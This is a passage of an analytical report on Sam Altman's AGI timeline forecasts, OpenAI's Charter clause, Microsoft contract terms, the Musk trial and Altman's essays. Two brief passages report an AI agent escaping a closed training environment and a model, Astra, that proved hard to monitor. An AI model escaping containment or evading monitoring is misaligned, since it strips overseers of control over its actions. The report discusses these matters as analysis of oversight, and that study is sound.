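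### What a year-end date implies for the clause

Altman's forecast puts OpenAI itself well inside the two-year window, provided that he was sincere and meant the Charter's kind of AGI. If he thought the company had a better-than-even chance of building AGI by 31 December 2026, he must have thought its chance of doing so by August 2028 was at least as high. Even a 30 per cent chance by December would have put OpenAI inside the window if he had given more than another 20 per cent to the following twenty months.

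The forecast does not oblige OpenAI to do anything, since the clause applies only to other organizations' projects and OpenAI made no promise to slow down when its own AGI was near. But the forecast affects which rivals could trigger the clause. Suppose OpenAI expects to reach AGI in December 2026, and a careful competitor has a 60 per cent chance of reaching it by the end of 2027 but almost no chance before then. The competitor is inside the two-year window, but OpenAI expects to finish first and so has no obligation to help. If OpenAI expected to need until 2030, the same competitor would be both close to AGI and ahead of OpenAI, and OpenAI would have to stop competing and help.

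An early date for OpenAI's success therefore makes the promise easier to avoid, even though it describes the situation the promise was meant for. Altman may not have had this in mind, since company leaders have plenty of other reasons to be optimistic about their products. But the person who estimates OpenAI's progress has an interest in the answer, and the Charter doesn't provide for anyone to check the estimate.

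The phrase "comes close to building AGI before we do" is also ambiguous, because "before we do" could mean "before we build AGI" or "before we come close to building it". On the first reading, a rival that started late and overtook OpenAI in the final months would still trigger the clause. On the second, no newcomer could trigger it once OpenAI had come close, and a sincere year-end forecast would mean that OpenAI had come close by August 2026 at the latest. The first reading fits the clause's purpose better, because a race in the final months is the most dangerous kind.

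If OpenAI has already built AGI, the clause no longer applies under either meaning, because no rival can get there first. Brockman raised this possibility at the Astra launch but did not formally declare AGI. If OpenAI did so, it would also be announcing that its promise to give way had expired.

### Comparing the sentence with the TIME statement

A critic could say that OpenAI and Altman contradict each other. The Charter's sentence is in the present tense, it was online in the same month as the forecast, and OpenAI had recommitted to the Charter less than a year before. People who read only the Charter would have no idea when AGI might arrive, whereas those who read only TIME would expect it by New Year.

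They do leave different impressions, but a contradiction requires more. "Uncertain" rules out only certainty, and Altman can expect something by December without being certain of it. Suppose that in August 2026 a forecaster picks one fixed definition of AGI and divides her belief about its arrival like this:

| Arrival | Probability |
|---|---|
| By the end of 2026 | 55% |
| During 2027 | 15% |
| During 2028 | 10% |
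| From 2029 to 2035 | 12% |
| After 2035, or never | 8% |

She can honestly say that AGI will probably arrive by the end of the year, even though she thinks there is a 45 per cent chance that it will not and a 30 per cent chance that it will take until at least 2028. To be 90 per cent sure of including the right date, she would have to extend her range to 2035. "The timeline to AGI remains uncertain" describes her view quite well.

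The Charter's sentence on an uncertain timeline would not describe the view of somebody who was 97 per cent sure of AGI by the end of December. Whether Altman contradicted the Charter therefore depends partly on how confident he was, which the summaries of his interview with Heath do not establish. He soon had reason to be less than certain. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, two days after the article appeared, according to Not For Private Gain. In September, Constantin reports, the company paused the training and testing of its most capable models because an agent had escaped from a closed training environment. Even a forecaster inside the company could hardly have known in August how many such interruptions there would be.

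The sentence may also record what OpenAI knew in 2018 and have since been overtaken by events. The Charter describes itself as the product of the previous two years, which supports this reading. By 2023 the company was willing to name a decade, and in 2026 its chief executive named a month. OpenAI also tends to leave governing documents unchanged after the facts change. Not For Private Gain points out that the company had not updated its Preparedness Framework since April 2025, despite saying it would review the framework at least once a year, so the document did not reflect the new corporate structure. That OpenAI left the sentence in place for eight years is therefore weak evidence that anyone there still thought about it.

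OpenAI's 2025 commitment to California and Delaware is weak evidence that the timeline sentence is still current. The states wanted the Charter for its principles, and the timeline sentence is part of the introduction. OpenAI's lawyers could have accepted the whole document without asking whether that sentence was up to date. It may well be stale, in that nobody would now choose it to summarize what OpenAI expects, but that does not make it false, since a timeline can become much shorter and remain uncertain.

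The strongest argument that Altman's prediction is compatible with the Charter's uncertain timeline is that the two may use different thresholds for AGI. Altman calling an internal system AGI does not settle when any system will meet the Charter's definition. Suppose he sees an 80 per cent chance that OpenAI will have a system he would call AGI by December, and a 25 per cent chance that such a system would meet the Charter's definition. If he would call any system that meets the Charter's definition AGI, his estimate for Charter AGI by December would be only 20 per cent. He could then be fairly confident about his own prediction while being quite uncertain about the Charter's timeline.

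Brockman's talk of an "AGI era" does not close this gap either, although he also called Astra a "generational leap", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). An era can begin before most of what defines it has happened, so a company could use the phrase for a model that performs some jobs very well and still be years from a model that outperforms people at most jobs.

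Compatibility is the best of these explanations, and it is consistent with the sentence being out of date. But if Altman avoids contradicting the Charter by using an easier definition of AGI, his forecast no longer shows that OpenAI is inside the two-year window, because the stop-and-assist clause uses the Charter's definition. With a 20 per cent chance by December, OpenAI would need more than another 30 percentage points over the following twenty months to reach the clause's better-than-even chance.

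## Contracts, finance and court records in which AGI had consequences

If OpenAI had declared AGI between July 2019 and October 2025, Microsoft could have lost its rights to OpenAI's newest technology. The two companies had removed that risk by August 2026, when Altman gave TIME his year-end forecast, so he could use the term "AGI" more freely than a year or two earlier.

### How the AGI clause worked

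Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its preferred partner for selling products based on its technology. OpenAI's announcement, which Willison quotes, limited the arrangement to "pre-AGI technologies", a restriction that became known as the AGI clause.

The contract stayed private until 2026, when it became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), a post from The Verge's trial coverage, the 36-page contract uses almost the same definition of AGI as the Charter. The one difference is that the contract refers to "a highly autonomous system", while the Charter uses the plural. The singular seems to rule out a collection of specialized systems, which the Charter allows.

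CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* quotes OpenAI's explanation that its nonprofit "board determines when we've attained AGI" and that Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms did not cover AGI. OpenAI's description of its structure no longer mentions either point. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it could veto major changes to the company. Such changes needed the approval of investors who had contributed most of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85 per cent, as the technology news site GeekWire found in court filings.

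Under OpenAI's own wording, if the board had declared a new model to be AGI, Microsoft would have had no right to that model but would presumably have kept the older ones. News reports often go further and say that a declaration would have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's technology altogether. Losing only the new model could still have hurt Microsoft badly, since it had built its Copilot assistants on OpenAI's models and would have had to compete against a much better one.

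The clause was meant to keep a technology that might change the world from ending up with a single profit-driven company, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*. Few people at Microsoft worried about it in 2019, when the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation*. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had written to colleagues in January 2018 that he saw no "immediate breakthrough in AGI" when he visited OpenAI a year earlier. Microsoft had therefore accepted the risk of a large loss in a situation it did not expect to arise.

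### The profit test

When Microsoft invested another $10 billion in 2023, the companies added a second concept, "Sufficient AGI". Under this test, The Decoder reports, Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that the company's AI could generate the maximum profits its investors were entitled to. OpenAI had limited those profits since 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, remarked that the cap was larger than 90 per cent of public companies.

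The Information put the total for the profit test at about $100 billion in December 2024, based on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. Microsoft's share was $92 billion. Evidence at the 2026 trial confirmed Microsoft's share. In a January 2023 memo to the board, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had projected a $92 billion return on a total investment of $13 billion. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, accepted the figures on the witness stand, according to GeekWire, and Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) also reported them. The memo supports the size of the profit test, but the public still depends on The Information for its exact wording.

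OpenAI could pass if its board found that its AI was capable of earning the money, even if it had not yet earned it. Microsoft, which had the most to lose, had some control over the decision because it had to approve the method the board used.

A footnote in Smith's memo also provided for the $92 billion target to rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025, reaching about $191 billion after four increases. If the test rose with it, a system that passed in 2024 could have failed in 2028 without becoming less capable.

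A system could pass the profit test without passing the Charter's. In a hypothetical case, a company builds a system that writes software and answers customers' calls better than people do, but is useless for anything else. Those two kinds of work make up 10 per cent of the economy. Customers pay $60 billion a year for the system and it costs $35 billion a year to run, so the company projects profits of $25 billion a year, or $100 billion over four years. The system passes the profit test as soon as the board and Microsoft accept that projection, even though people are still better at the other 90 per cent of the work.

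A system could also meet the Charter's definition long before it passed the profit test, because the test depended on competition and prices as well as on what the AI could do. If a system outperformed people at 70 per cent of all work but five competitors sold something just as good, competition might drive the price down until each company earned only $1 billion a year. At that rate, the system's owner would need a century to earn $100 billion.

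It is unclear whether the profit test replaced the original definition. The Information's 2024 report, which Willison quotes, said AGI would be achieved "only" when OpenAI's systems could generate the profits. The Decoder describes the test as an expansion of the original clause. If so, the board could still use the older definition for at least some purposes.

### The expert panel and the end of the trigger

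By 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft were in conflict over the clause. OpenAI wanted to restructure, and Microsoft could block it. Fortune (2025) reports that people saw OpenAI's power to declare AGI as leverage over Microsoft, which reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare it too early. According to The Decoder, Altman was suggesting that AGI was near, while Nadella dismissed such talk as "AGI hype" and proposed a different test, global economic growth of 10 per cent a year. The companies also discussed replacing AGI with superintelligence in the contract, which would have raised the threshold.

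OpenAI and Microsoft reached an agreement in October 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI, and that Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 even if OpenAI reached AGI before then. If the panel had verified AGI, OpenAI would still have stopped paying Microsoft a share of its revenue, which was reportedly about 20 per cent. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* points out that neither company explained how the panel would work or which definition of AGI it would use.

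The October agreement also gave Microsoft separate rights to OpenAI's confidential research, including models meant only for internal use, the kind of system Altman later described to TIME. Those rights lasted until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Under those terms, Altman calling an internal model AGI would not have affected Microsoft unless OpenAI formally declared AGI and the panel agreed.

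In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said jointly that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed. On 27 April they revised the deal again. Under the new terms, OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider.

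| Version | Test for AGI | Who decided | What AGI would have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Nearly the Charter definition | OpenAI's nonprofit board | Microsoft had no right to the AGI system |
| 2023 | Ability to earn investors' maximum profits | The board, using a method Microsoft approved | Microsoft's exclusive rights would end |
| October 2025 | Unclear | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Microsoft's exclusive rights, revenue share and access to research would end |
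| April 2026 | None announced | Nobody | Revenue share and licence to models and products continue regardless |

Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead. The phrase he relied on covers only the payments, and the renewed licence covers only models and products, so neither shows what happened to Microsoft's separate right to OpenAI's research. But Brockman said at the Astra launch that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract, which supports Willison's broader conclusion.

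In April, OpenAI gave up the October terms, under which its payments to Microsoft would have stopped years early if the panel had verified AGI at the end of 2026. That might suggest that OpenAI did not expect to have AGI by then. The Sources newsletter issue *OpenAI goes to court as AGI loses its meaning* offers another explanation, that OpenAI wanted computing power from companies such as Amazon more than whatever AGI was worth under the contract.

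The new terms also cap OpenAI's payments, at $38 billion according to a report by The Information that GeekWire cites. Suppose OpenAI expected $400 billion in revenue through 2030. At 20 per cent, it would have paid Microsoft $80 billion under the old terms if the panel never verified AGI, and nothing if the panel verified it at the start. Under the new terms it would pay $38 billion either way. The old terms would have been cheaper on average only if OpenAI put the chance of early verification above 52.5 per cent. OpenAI could therefore have thought AGI by December quite likely and still have signed, especially if it doubted that a panel would agree.

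### What the Musk trial recorded

The jury trial in Musk's lawsuit began on the day of the April revision. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI with Altman and others, accused the company and its leaders of abandoning its charitable mission. In May the jury sided with OpenAI, whose lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026).

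In Musk v. OpenAI, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jurors that "this isn't a technical case" and barred both sides from going into detail about AGI's risks, according to The Information's *AGI Is the Elephant in the Musk v. OpenAI Courtroom*. Because OpenAI's mission is about AGI, the trial might otherwise have forced Altman to say under oath what AGI is or when he expected it. The lawyers were arguing about broken promises, and either side could win without a date for AGI.

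Altman neither defines AGI nor gives a date for it in any of his emails and texts in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), which lists the exhibits released by 1 May. In June 2015 he proposed a laboratory to "create the first general AI", and in October 2022 he told Musk that OpenAI needed a structure that would let it raise capital and still "give the AGI to humanity". The reports of his testimony are about control and money. He said worries about who would control AGI were part of the reason for founding OpenAI, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026). He also argued a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

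Altman came closer to an estimate in an August 2018 email to Musk. He wrote that he did not plan to take any equity in OpenAI's new for-profit company, but might want some if OpenAI turned out to be building "something valuable" instead of AGI. He evidently thought that OpenAI might fail to build AGI. The terms he attached included a warning to investors that it was hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". This implies that AGI was a real possibility during the life of the investment, though the warning gives no year.

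Musk's testimony also differs from OpenAI's 2019 statement on what AGI would mean for the for-profit company. Musk testified that the company would cease to exist once somebody had "figured out" AGI, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. When OpenAI created the company in 2019, it wrote that it hoped to work out how to make a return only after it had built safe AGI.

### Whether the forecast serves OpenAI's finances

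Critics often object that Altman's predictions help him raise money. OpenAI has justified its need for money by pointing to AGI since at least early 2017, when its founders decided that the computing power to build it would cost billions. In an email from that July, which OpenAI has published, Sutskever wrote that he thought the company could build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware. By October 2025, OpenAI had agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft alone. With commitments like that, it needs investors to expect enormous revenue, and the prospect of AGI within months gives them a good reason to.

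The planned share listing strengthens the objection. OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's AI company were all moving towards 2026 listings expected to be among the largest ever, so each had a reason to appear ahead. Altman has since ruled out a 2026 listing, telling Shontell in September that it was "ill-timed" because of safety concerns. The delay makes it unlikely that he made the August forecast to sell shares that autumn, but it does not remove the motive, because a 2027 listing would also benefit from an announcement of AGI in December 2026.

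One reply is that Altman had the same interest when he gave later dates. He did not promise AGI within months when OpenAI raised money from Microsoft in 2019, 2021 and 2023, and in January 2025, when OpenAI still needed a great deal of money, he told people to lower their expectations. A constant interest cannot by itself explain why his dates moved. But the interest had grown by 2026, when OpenAI needed far more money than in 2019 and was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time.

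There is also little sign that AGI dates persuaded OpenAI's most important investor, Microsoft. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, pushed for the 2019 investment because he was "very, very worried" about how far Microsoft had fallen behind Google. According to GeekWire's description of notes by Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, Altman told employees in 2022 that OpenAI had to reach $100 million in revenue to justify Microsoft's next investment. Nadella later described talk of imminent AGI as hype, while Microsoft held a large stake in OpenAI. Early AGI was also partly bad news for Microsoft while the AGI clause was in force. Since April 2026, however, a declaration of AGI no longer threatens Microsoft's income from OpenAI, and members of the public who buy shares in a listing may be easier to impress.

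A strong motive for making a forecast reduces how much people can learn from it, but does not show that it is false. Suppose an investor gives OpenAI a 30 per cent chance of having AGI by December, by her own definition. She thinks Altman would predict it nine times out of ten if it was going to happen and one time out of ten if it was not. His prediction should raise her estimate to 79 per cent. If she decides that his financial interests would lead him to predict it six times out of ten even when it was not going to happen, her estimate should rise only to 39 per cent. If he would be equally likely to predict it either way, her estimate should stay at 30 per cent. She would need other evidence, such as poor results from OpenAI's models, to lower it.

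Altman's interests may matter more when he judges whether his forecast came true than when he made it. In August he could not know exactly what OpenAI's next model would do. By December he would know much more, but he would also have a share listing ahead and no expert panel to check his answer.

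## Altman's essays from 2015 to 2026

Altman has written about machine intelligence since 2015, mostly on his blog and later also on OpenAI's website. He gave no date for AGI in any of his main essays. The dates he did give were for superintelligence or for a narrower ability, such as making discoveries. The forecast he gave TIME in August 2026 therefore has no direct predecessor in his essays.

Altman showed drafts of his first essay on the subject to a few people, and thanked three others for reviewing one in 2025. He took care over at least some of these essays, so hedges such as "possible" and "may" were probably deliberate.

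### Danger at an unknown distance

In early 2015 Altman ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, and OpenAI did not yet exist. In *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015), he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He argued that such a machine could wipe people out without hating them, because the resources people need could be useful for most goals. He compared this to the way people wash their hands without any ill will towards the bacteria.

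Altman did not define superhuman machine intelligence beyond saying that it would surpass human intelligence, which puts it closer to superintelligence than to AGI. He found it "extremely hard to put a timeframe on" and thought it difficult to have strong opinions about whether it was ten or a hundred years away (2025 or 2115). In *Machine intelligence, part 2* (2015), he wrote that it was "probably still decades" off, which implies 2035 at the earliest, but he had just explained why nobody should rely much on such a guess.

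Altman thought the timing of AGI was hard to predict, partly because computing power and human-written programs were both improving exponentially, and self-improving software would add to this. Progress could look slow for a long time and then become very fast. Timing was also hard to predict because nobody understood how human intelligence worked. If it came from a few algorithms running on a lot of computing power, researchers might be "one algorithm away". They might also be completely off track, and Altman admitted that forty years of work had brought little progress on learning and creativity.

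He also complained that people redefine machine intelligence whenever a program gets good at something, as they had with chess. He made a similar complaint in July 2026, when he said that people in 2019 would have called today's models AGI. But by then he had also changed his own standard to one that those models did not quite meet.

Altman's firmest opinion in 2015 was that it was "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to believe that superhuman machine intelligence would be very dangerous but was either never going to happen or definitely very far off. He objected to the certainty in this view but did not propose a short timeline.

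Altman was a little bolder in *The Merge* (2017). He reported that most guesses in Silicon Valley were that humans and machines would merge between 2025 and 2075 or, failing that, that AI or a genetically enhanced species would overtake people in those years. He gave no year himself but thought it would probably happen "sooner than most people think". He may have had in mind a date before about 2050 if "most people" meant the guessers in Silicon Valley, but the phrase fits almost any year if he meant the general public, many of whom may never have considered the question.

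Altman was even vaguer about what the merger was than about its date. He thought it could mean plugging electrodes into people's brains, or just people becoming close friends with a chatbot. He believed it had begun a few years earlier, because phones and social media already influenced what people did and felt. A forecast of something that has already started and has no definite end is almost impossible to prove wrong. But he was confident about where it led, writing that "superhuman AI is going to happen" unless humanity destroyed itself first.

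In April 2022, when OpenAI introduced its image generator DALL·E 2, Altman wrote that predictions about AI were very difficult to make. As an example, he said that a decade earlier most people had expected AI to affect physical labour first, then mental work, and creative work last, if ever, but the order now seemed to be reversed. He also thought that Copilot, an AI coding assistant, was still very far from being able to create a full program.

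Altman was more willing to give dates for other technologies. In July 2022 he wrote that Helion, a nuclear fusion company he had invested in, was on pace by 2024 to get more energy out of a fusion reaction than it put in. That forecast gave a measurable result and a year, and his essays on AI up to then had given neither.

### Two essays in 2023

Altman published *Planning for AGI and beyond* on 24 February 2023, three months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. He defined AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which is a higher standard than matching people. He gave no date and did not assume AGI would be achieved, writing "if AGI is successfully created". He warned that progress "could hit a wall" and noted that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far.

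He had clearer expectations of what would come after AGI. He considered the first AGI one point on a continuum of intelligence and thought progress would probably continue beyond it. In his view, an AGI that could speed up its own development might cause major changes surprisingly quickly. Even if the transition began slowly, he expected its final stages to be fast. These views gave him little reason to expect a gap of decades between AGI and superintelligence, so the dates he later gave for superintelligence are also evidence of when he expected AGI.

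The first of those dates came in May 2023, in *Governance of superintelligence*, which he wrote with Brockman and Sutskever. They described superintelligence as AI dramatically more capable than even AGI. They thought it "conceivable", an even weaker word than "could", that within ten years (by May 2033) AI systems would exceed experts in most domains and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations.

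Their threshold is also easier to reach than it sounds. Exceeding experts in most domains is close to what the Charter requires of AGI, so the main difference between superintelligence and AGI has to be the comparison with a corporation. But a company can increase output by running more copies of the same system. If one copy did the work of five employees, 60,000 copies would match the output of a corporation of 300,000 people, even if no copy was better at anything than the corporation's best employee. Whether that counts as superintelligence or as many copies of an AGI depends on whether "superintelligence" refers to output or ability.

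Two months later, Sutskever and Leike wrote in an announcement that superintelligence could arrive "this decade", which brought the date forward by more than three years. Altman did not sign the announcement.

### "A few thousand days"

Altman gave his best-known date in *The Intelligence Age*, posted on 23 September 2024: "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days (!)". Chris Morris (2024) quoted the sentence in Fortune a day later, in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*. Altman also discussed superintelligence in his January 2025 essay, *Reflections*, but he did not use the phrase "a few thousand days" or give any other date for superintelligence there.

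Counted from the day Altman posted the essay, "a few thousand days" most naturally ends between 16 March 2030 (2,000 days) and 10 December 2032 (3,000 days), since "a few" normally means more than one and fewer than many. Allowing 5,000 days extends the range to June 2038. Each additional thousand days adds almost two years and nine months, so the phrase is much less precise than a count of days suggests. It also makes the wait sound short, because most people do not immediately recognize 3,000 days as more than eight years.

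"It is possible" is a little stronger than "conceivable", but it does not mean Altman thought superintelligence was more likely than not by 2032. The later end of his range had also barely moved. In May 2023 he and his co-authors had looked ahead to May 2033, five months after the 3,000 days end. The new phrase attracted more attention, but it may have reflected little more than the fact that sixteen months had passed.

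Altman's "a few thousand days" in 2024 referred to superintelligence, while his "by the end of the year" in 2026 referred to AGI, so comparing the two doesn't show that he cut several years from his timeline. Both statements would be right if OpenAI had AGI in December 2026 and superintelligence followed three to six years later, between 2030 and 2032.

### Knowing how to build AGI

On 5 January 2025, Altman posted *Reflections*, a personal essay about OpenAI's first nine years and his brief dismissal as its chief executive in 2023. He wrote that OpenAI was now confident that it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". Altman was claiming to have a method, which could still take years to carry out, though many readers could read this as a claim that AGI was imminent.

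His next essay, *Three Observations* (February 2025), helps explain how far apart the two can be. Altman wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, chiefly computing power and data. On this rule, each equal step up in intelligence requires multiplying the resources by the same factor. Suppose that AGI is three steps above the best current model and that each step takes ten times the resources. A company that knows this knows how to build AGI: it needs a thousand times what it has now. But it could need very different amounts of time:

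| Growth in resources each year | Time needed to reach AGI |
|---|---|
| Tenfold | 3 years |
| Threefold | 6.3 years |
| Twofold | 10 years |

Altman argued that the economic value of intelligence rises so steeply that he saw no reason for investment to stop growing exponentially in the near future. If investors became unwilling to pay for the next step, AGI would come later even if OpenAI was completely right about the method.

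A missed date would not refute the claim either. If there were still no AGI in 2035, Altman could say OpenAI had known how to build it but lacked enough chips. The claim would be false if AGI turned out to require an idea that OpenAI did not have in January 2025. Continual learning, which Altman listed in July 2026 among the things still missing, may be such an idea. If it requires a new research advance, OpenAI did not know in January 2025 how to build AGI that learns continually.

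Altman could reply that he meant AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", and that the older understanding did not require continual learning. This is plausible, but he did not say which understanding he meant, and OpenAI had by then used at least two: the Charter's definition about economically valuable work and the 2023 wording about being generally smarter than humans. He also wrote in *Reflections* that there was "still so much we don't know", which suggests he was not claiming to have a complete method.

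Altman did write in the essay that he believed the first AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, "may" join the workforce in 2025 and materially change what companies produce. He also wrote that he was "pretty confident that in the next few years, everyone will see what we see". BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Talks AGI, AI Workers, And AI Superintelligence* reported this as a belief that superintelligence could happen in a few years, but Altman was predicting that other people would come to share his view in that time, whether or not superintelligence had arrived by then.

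In *Three Observations*, Altman called AGI "a weakly defined term" but defined it as a system that can "tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields". This definition is much easier to satisfy than the Charter's because the system only has to match people, doesn't have to cover most work, and need not be autonomous. He thought systems that "start to point to AGI" were already coming into view.

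In a footnote, he said he did not mean to change the definitions that governed OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft. He called the footnote silly and blamed journalists looking for clicks. It was still a sensible precaution, because the AGI clause was still in force in February 2025 and Microsoft could have lost a lot if OpenAI's board had adopted such a loose definition.

*Three Observations* also contains the most exact threshold in any of the essays. Altman imagined a software agent that could do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience at a top company could do, on tasks lasting up to a couple of days. It would need a lot of supervision and would not have the biggest new ideas. This description specifies whom to compare the system with, how long the tasks are and how much help it may have, all of which the Charter leaves open. But Altman said only that the agent would come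 "eventually".

When he did give a year, the threshold became vague. He wrote that anyone in 2035 should be able to command intellectual capacity equal to that of everyone in 2025. There is no agreed way to add up the intellectual capacity of eight billion people, so it would be hard to tell in 2035 whether he had been right.

### From AGI to superintelligence

Altman had already written in *Reflections* that OpenAI was beginning to aim beyond AGI. Five months later, in *The Gentle Singularity*, superintelligence had almost replaced AGI as his subject. Altman (2025) used the term "AGI" once and "superintelligence" five times, and described OpenAI as a superintelligence research company before anything else. In his one reference to AGI, he asked readers to think back to 2020 and imagine how "something close to AGI by 2025" would have sounded, so he evidently thought the world already had something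 close to it.

He opened the essay with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Nothing can escape from inside a black hole's event horizon, so the metaphor implies that humanity could no longer turn back. It doesn't indicate how long the rest of the takeoff would take. Altman also wrote that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence". That could still mean a few thousand days, since five to seven years is close compared with the "decades" he spoke of in 2015.

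His reasons for optimism were again largely about method. He wrote that the least likely part of the work was over, and that the scientific insights behind GPT-4 and o3, an OpenAI model that works through problems step by step, would take people "very far". This extends the claim in *Reflections* from AGI towards superintelligence, although he acknowledged that parts of the path were still unclear. He also expected AI to speed up AI research. He thought progress would obviously be very different if researchers could do a decade's work in a year, or even a month, but he did not say when that might happen.

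The essay also has a short schedule:

- 2025 "has seen" agents that can do real cognitive work.
- 2026 "will likely see" systems that can figure out novel insights.
- 2027 "may see" robots that can do tasks in the real world.

Altman became less confident as he looked further ahead. His June 2025 prediction that AI would produce novel insights in 2026 is the closest his essays come to the forecast he gave TIME. He later called Astra's expected ability to invent things "AGI-like", so he had predicted something close to that ability more than a year before he predicted AGI itself. But he called novel insights only likely, and he did not say that a system capable of them would be AGI.

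He also argued that the singularity would happen bit by bit. He wrote that technological progress looks vertical looking ahead and flat looking back, but is one smooth curve. Any date for AGI therefore depends partly on where one chooses to draw a line on that curve, which helps explain why he later spoke of a system that *he* would call AGI.

In *Abundant Intelligence* (September 2025), Altman tied AI progress to electricity rather than to dates. He wrote that "maybe with 10 gigawatts of compute" AI could work out how to cure cancer. He wanted OpenAI to build a factory that could produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. At that rate, ten gigawatts would take ten weeks, but reaching that rate would take years, and he did not say how many. He did not mention AGI or superintelligence.

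By the end of 2025, he had put these expectations in writing:

| Essay | What he expected | When | How sure he was |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Machine intelligence* (2015) | Machines that surpass human intelligence | Probably decades away | Very likely at some point |
| *The Merge* (2017) | People merge with machines or fall behind them | Sooner than most people think | Probably |
| *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023) | Systems generally smarter than humans | No date | Unsure; progress could stop |
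| *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023) | Above expert level in most domains, with a large corporation's output | By May 2033 | Conceivable |
| *The Intelligence Age* (September 2024) | Superintelligence | About 2030 to 2032 | Possible |
| *Reflections* (January 2025) | AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" | No date | Confident of the method |
| *Three Observations* (February 2025) | Human-level ability in many fields | No date | First signs coming into view |
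| *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) | Superintelligence | "Close" | Stated as fact |

### The essays of 2026

Altman wrote several more pieces in 2026, and the early ones contained less about timing. In April somebody threw a firebomb at his San Francisco house, and he responded on his blog. Semafor's *Altman links attack to ‘great anxiety’ over AI* (2026) quotes him as writing that fear of AI was justified and that the world was witnessing its largest change "in a long time, and perhaps ever". According to PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it*, he also thought the technology made people "do crazy things". These remarks are about how much AI would change and don't indicate when he expected AGI.

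Two weeks later, in *Our principles*, he mentioned AGI only in passing. TechRadar's *‘We will learn quickly and course-correct’* compared the document with *The Gentle Singularity* and concluded that his language had softened significantly. His tone did change, but that is poor evidence that he had lengthened his timeline. A company's statement of principles has a different purpose from a personal essay, and four months later he predicted AGI by December. He also published *Our principles* on 26 April, the day before the Musk trial began and OpenAI announced its new terms with Microsoft, when he had good reason to avoid dramatic statements about AGI.

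Altman gave a date again on 8 June. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) said OpenAI believed that by March 2028 it "may have a significant fraction" of its research done by AI systems working with its own researchers. The company's other main goals were to accelerate the economy and to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". The essay gave no date for personal AGI, and the phrase makes AGI sound more like a product that people own than an event in history.

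The March 2028 date is hard to reconcile with the forecast Altman gave TIME eleven weeks later. If OpenAI had a system in December 2026 that outperformed people at most valuable work, it should not need another fifteen months to have AI do a significant fraction of its research. Research may be among the last kinds of work that AI masters, and a company needs time to reorganize around a new system. Altman may also have become more optimistic over the summer, or he and Pachocki may have meant a very large fraction by "significant." But the simplest explanation is that the AGI he expected by December was less capable than the AGI defined in the Charter, and people would still do most research.

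In a short post on X in July, Altman admitted that OpenAI had not had its best twelve months and took most of the blame, according to ThePrint's *Sam Altman takes responsibility for OpenAI struggles* (2026). He reviewed the year at more length on the podcast *Invest Like the Best*, where he called AGI very close.

The last essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, appeared on 30 November. According to Constantin, Altman and Brockman wrote in it that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrendered humanity's control over its future. They also thought society should decide how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence.

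In 2017 Altman wrote that the growing entanglement of people and AI "probably cannot be stopped", because science eventually achieves whatever the laws of physics allow. In 2026 he treated superintelligence as something people could limit or refuse. The Nation (2026) described a related change, from his 2017 view that merging with machines was humanity's best hope to a May 2026 post in which he said OpenAI wanted to build tools, "not entities to replace" people. It suggested that the newer message was meant to calm people worried about their jobs.

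That may be part of the explanation, but his two positions on stopping AI are not quite opposites. Altman and Brockman asked every leading laboratory to make the same commitment, and in 2017 Altman had already called for worldwide coordination and warned that it would be slow. But he now described coordination as a way to set an upper limit on AI, whereas he had once expected people to merge with it.

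A limit on superintelligence could also delay AGI, which is less capable, because Altman and Brockman proposed that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI was already finding Astra harder to monitor than it wanted. If less of its successor's reasoning were visible, a rule like this could hold up the system that Altman expected to call AGI, well before anyone had built a superintelligence.

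## Altman's interviews and public remarks from 2016 to early 2026

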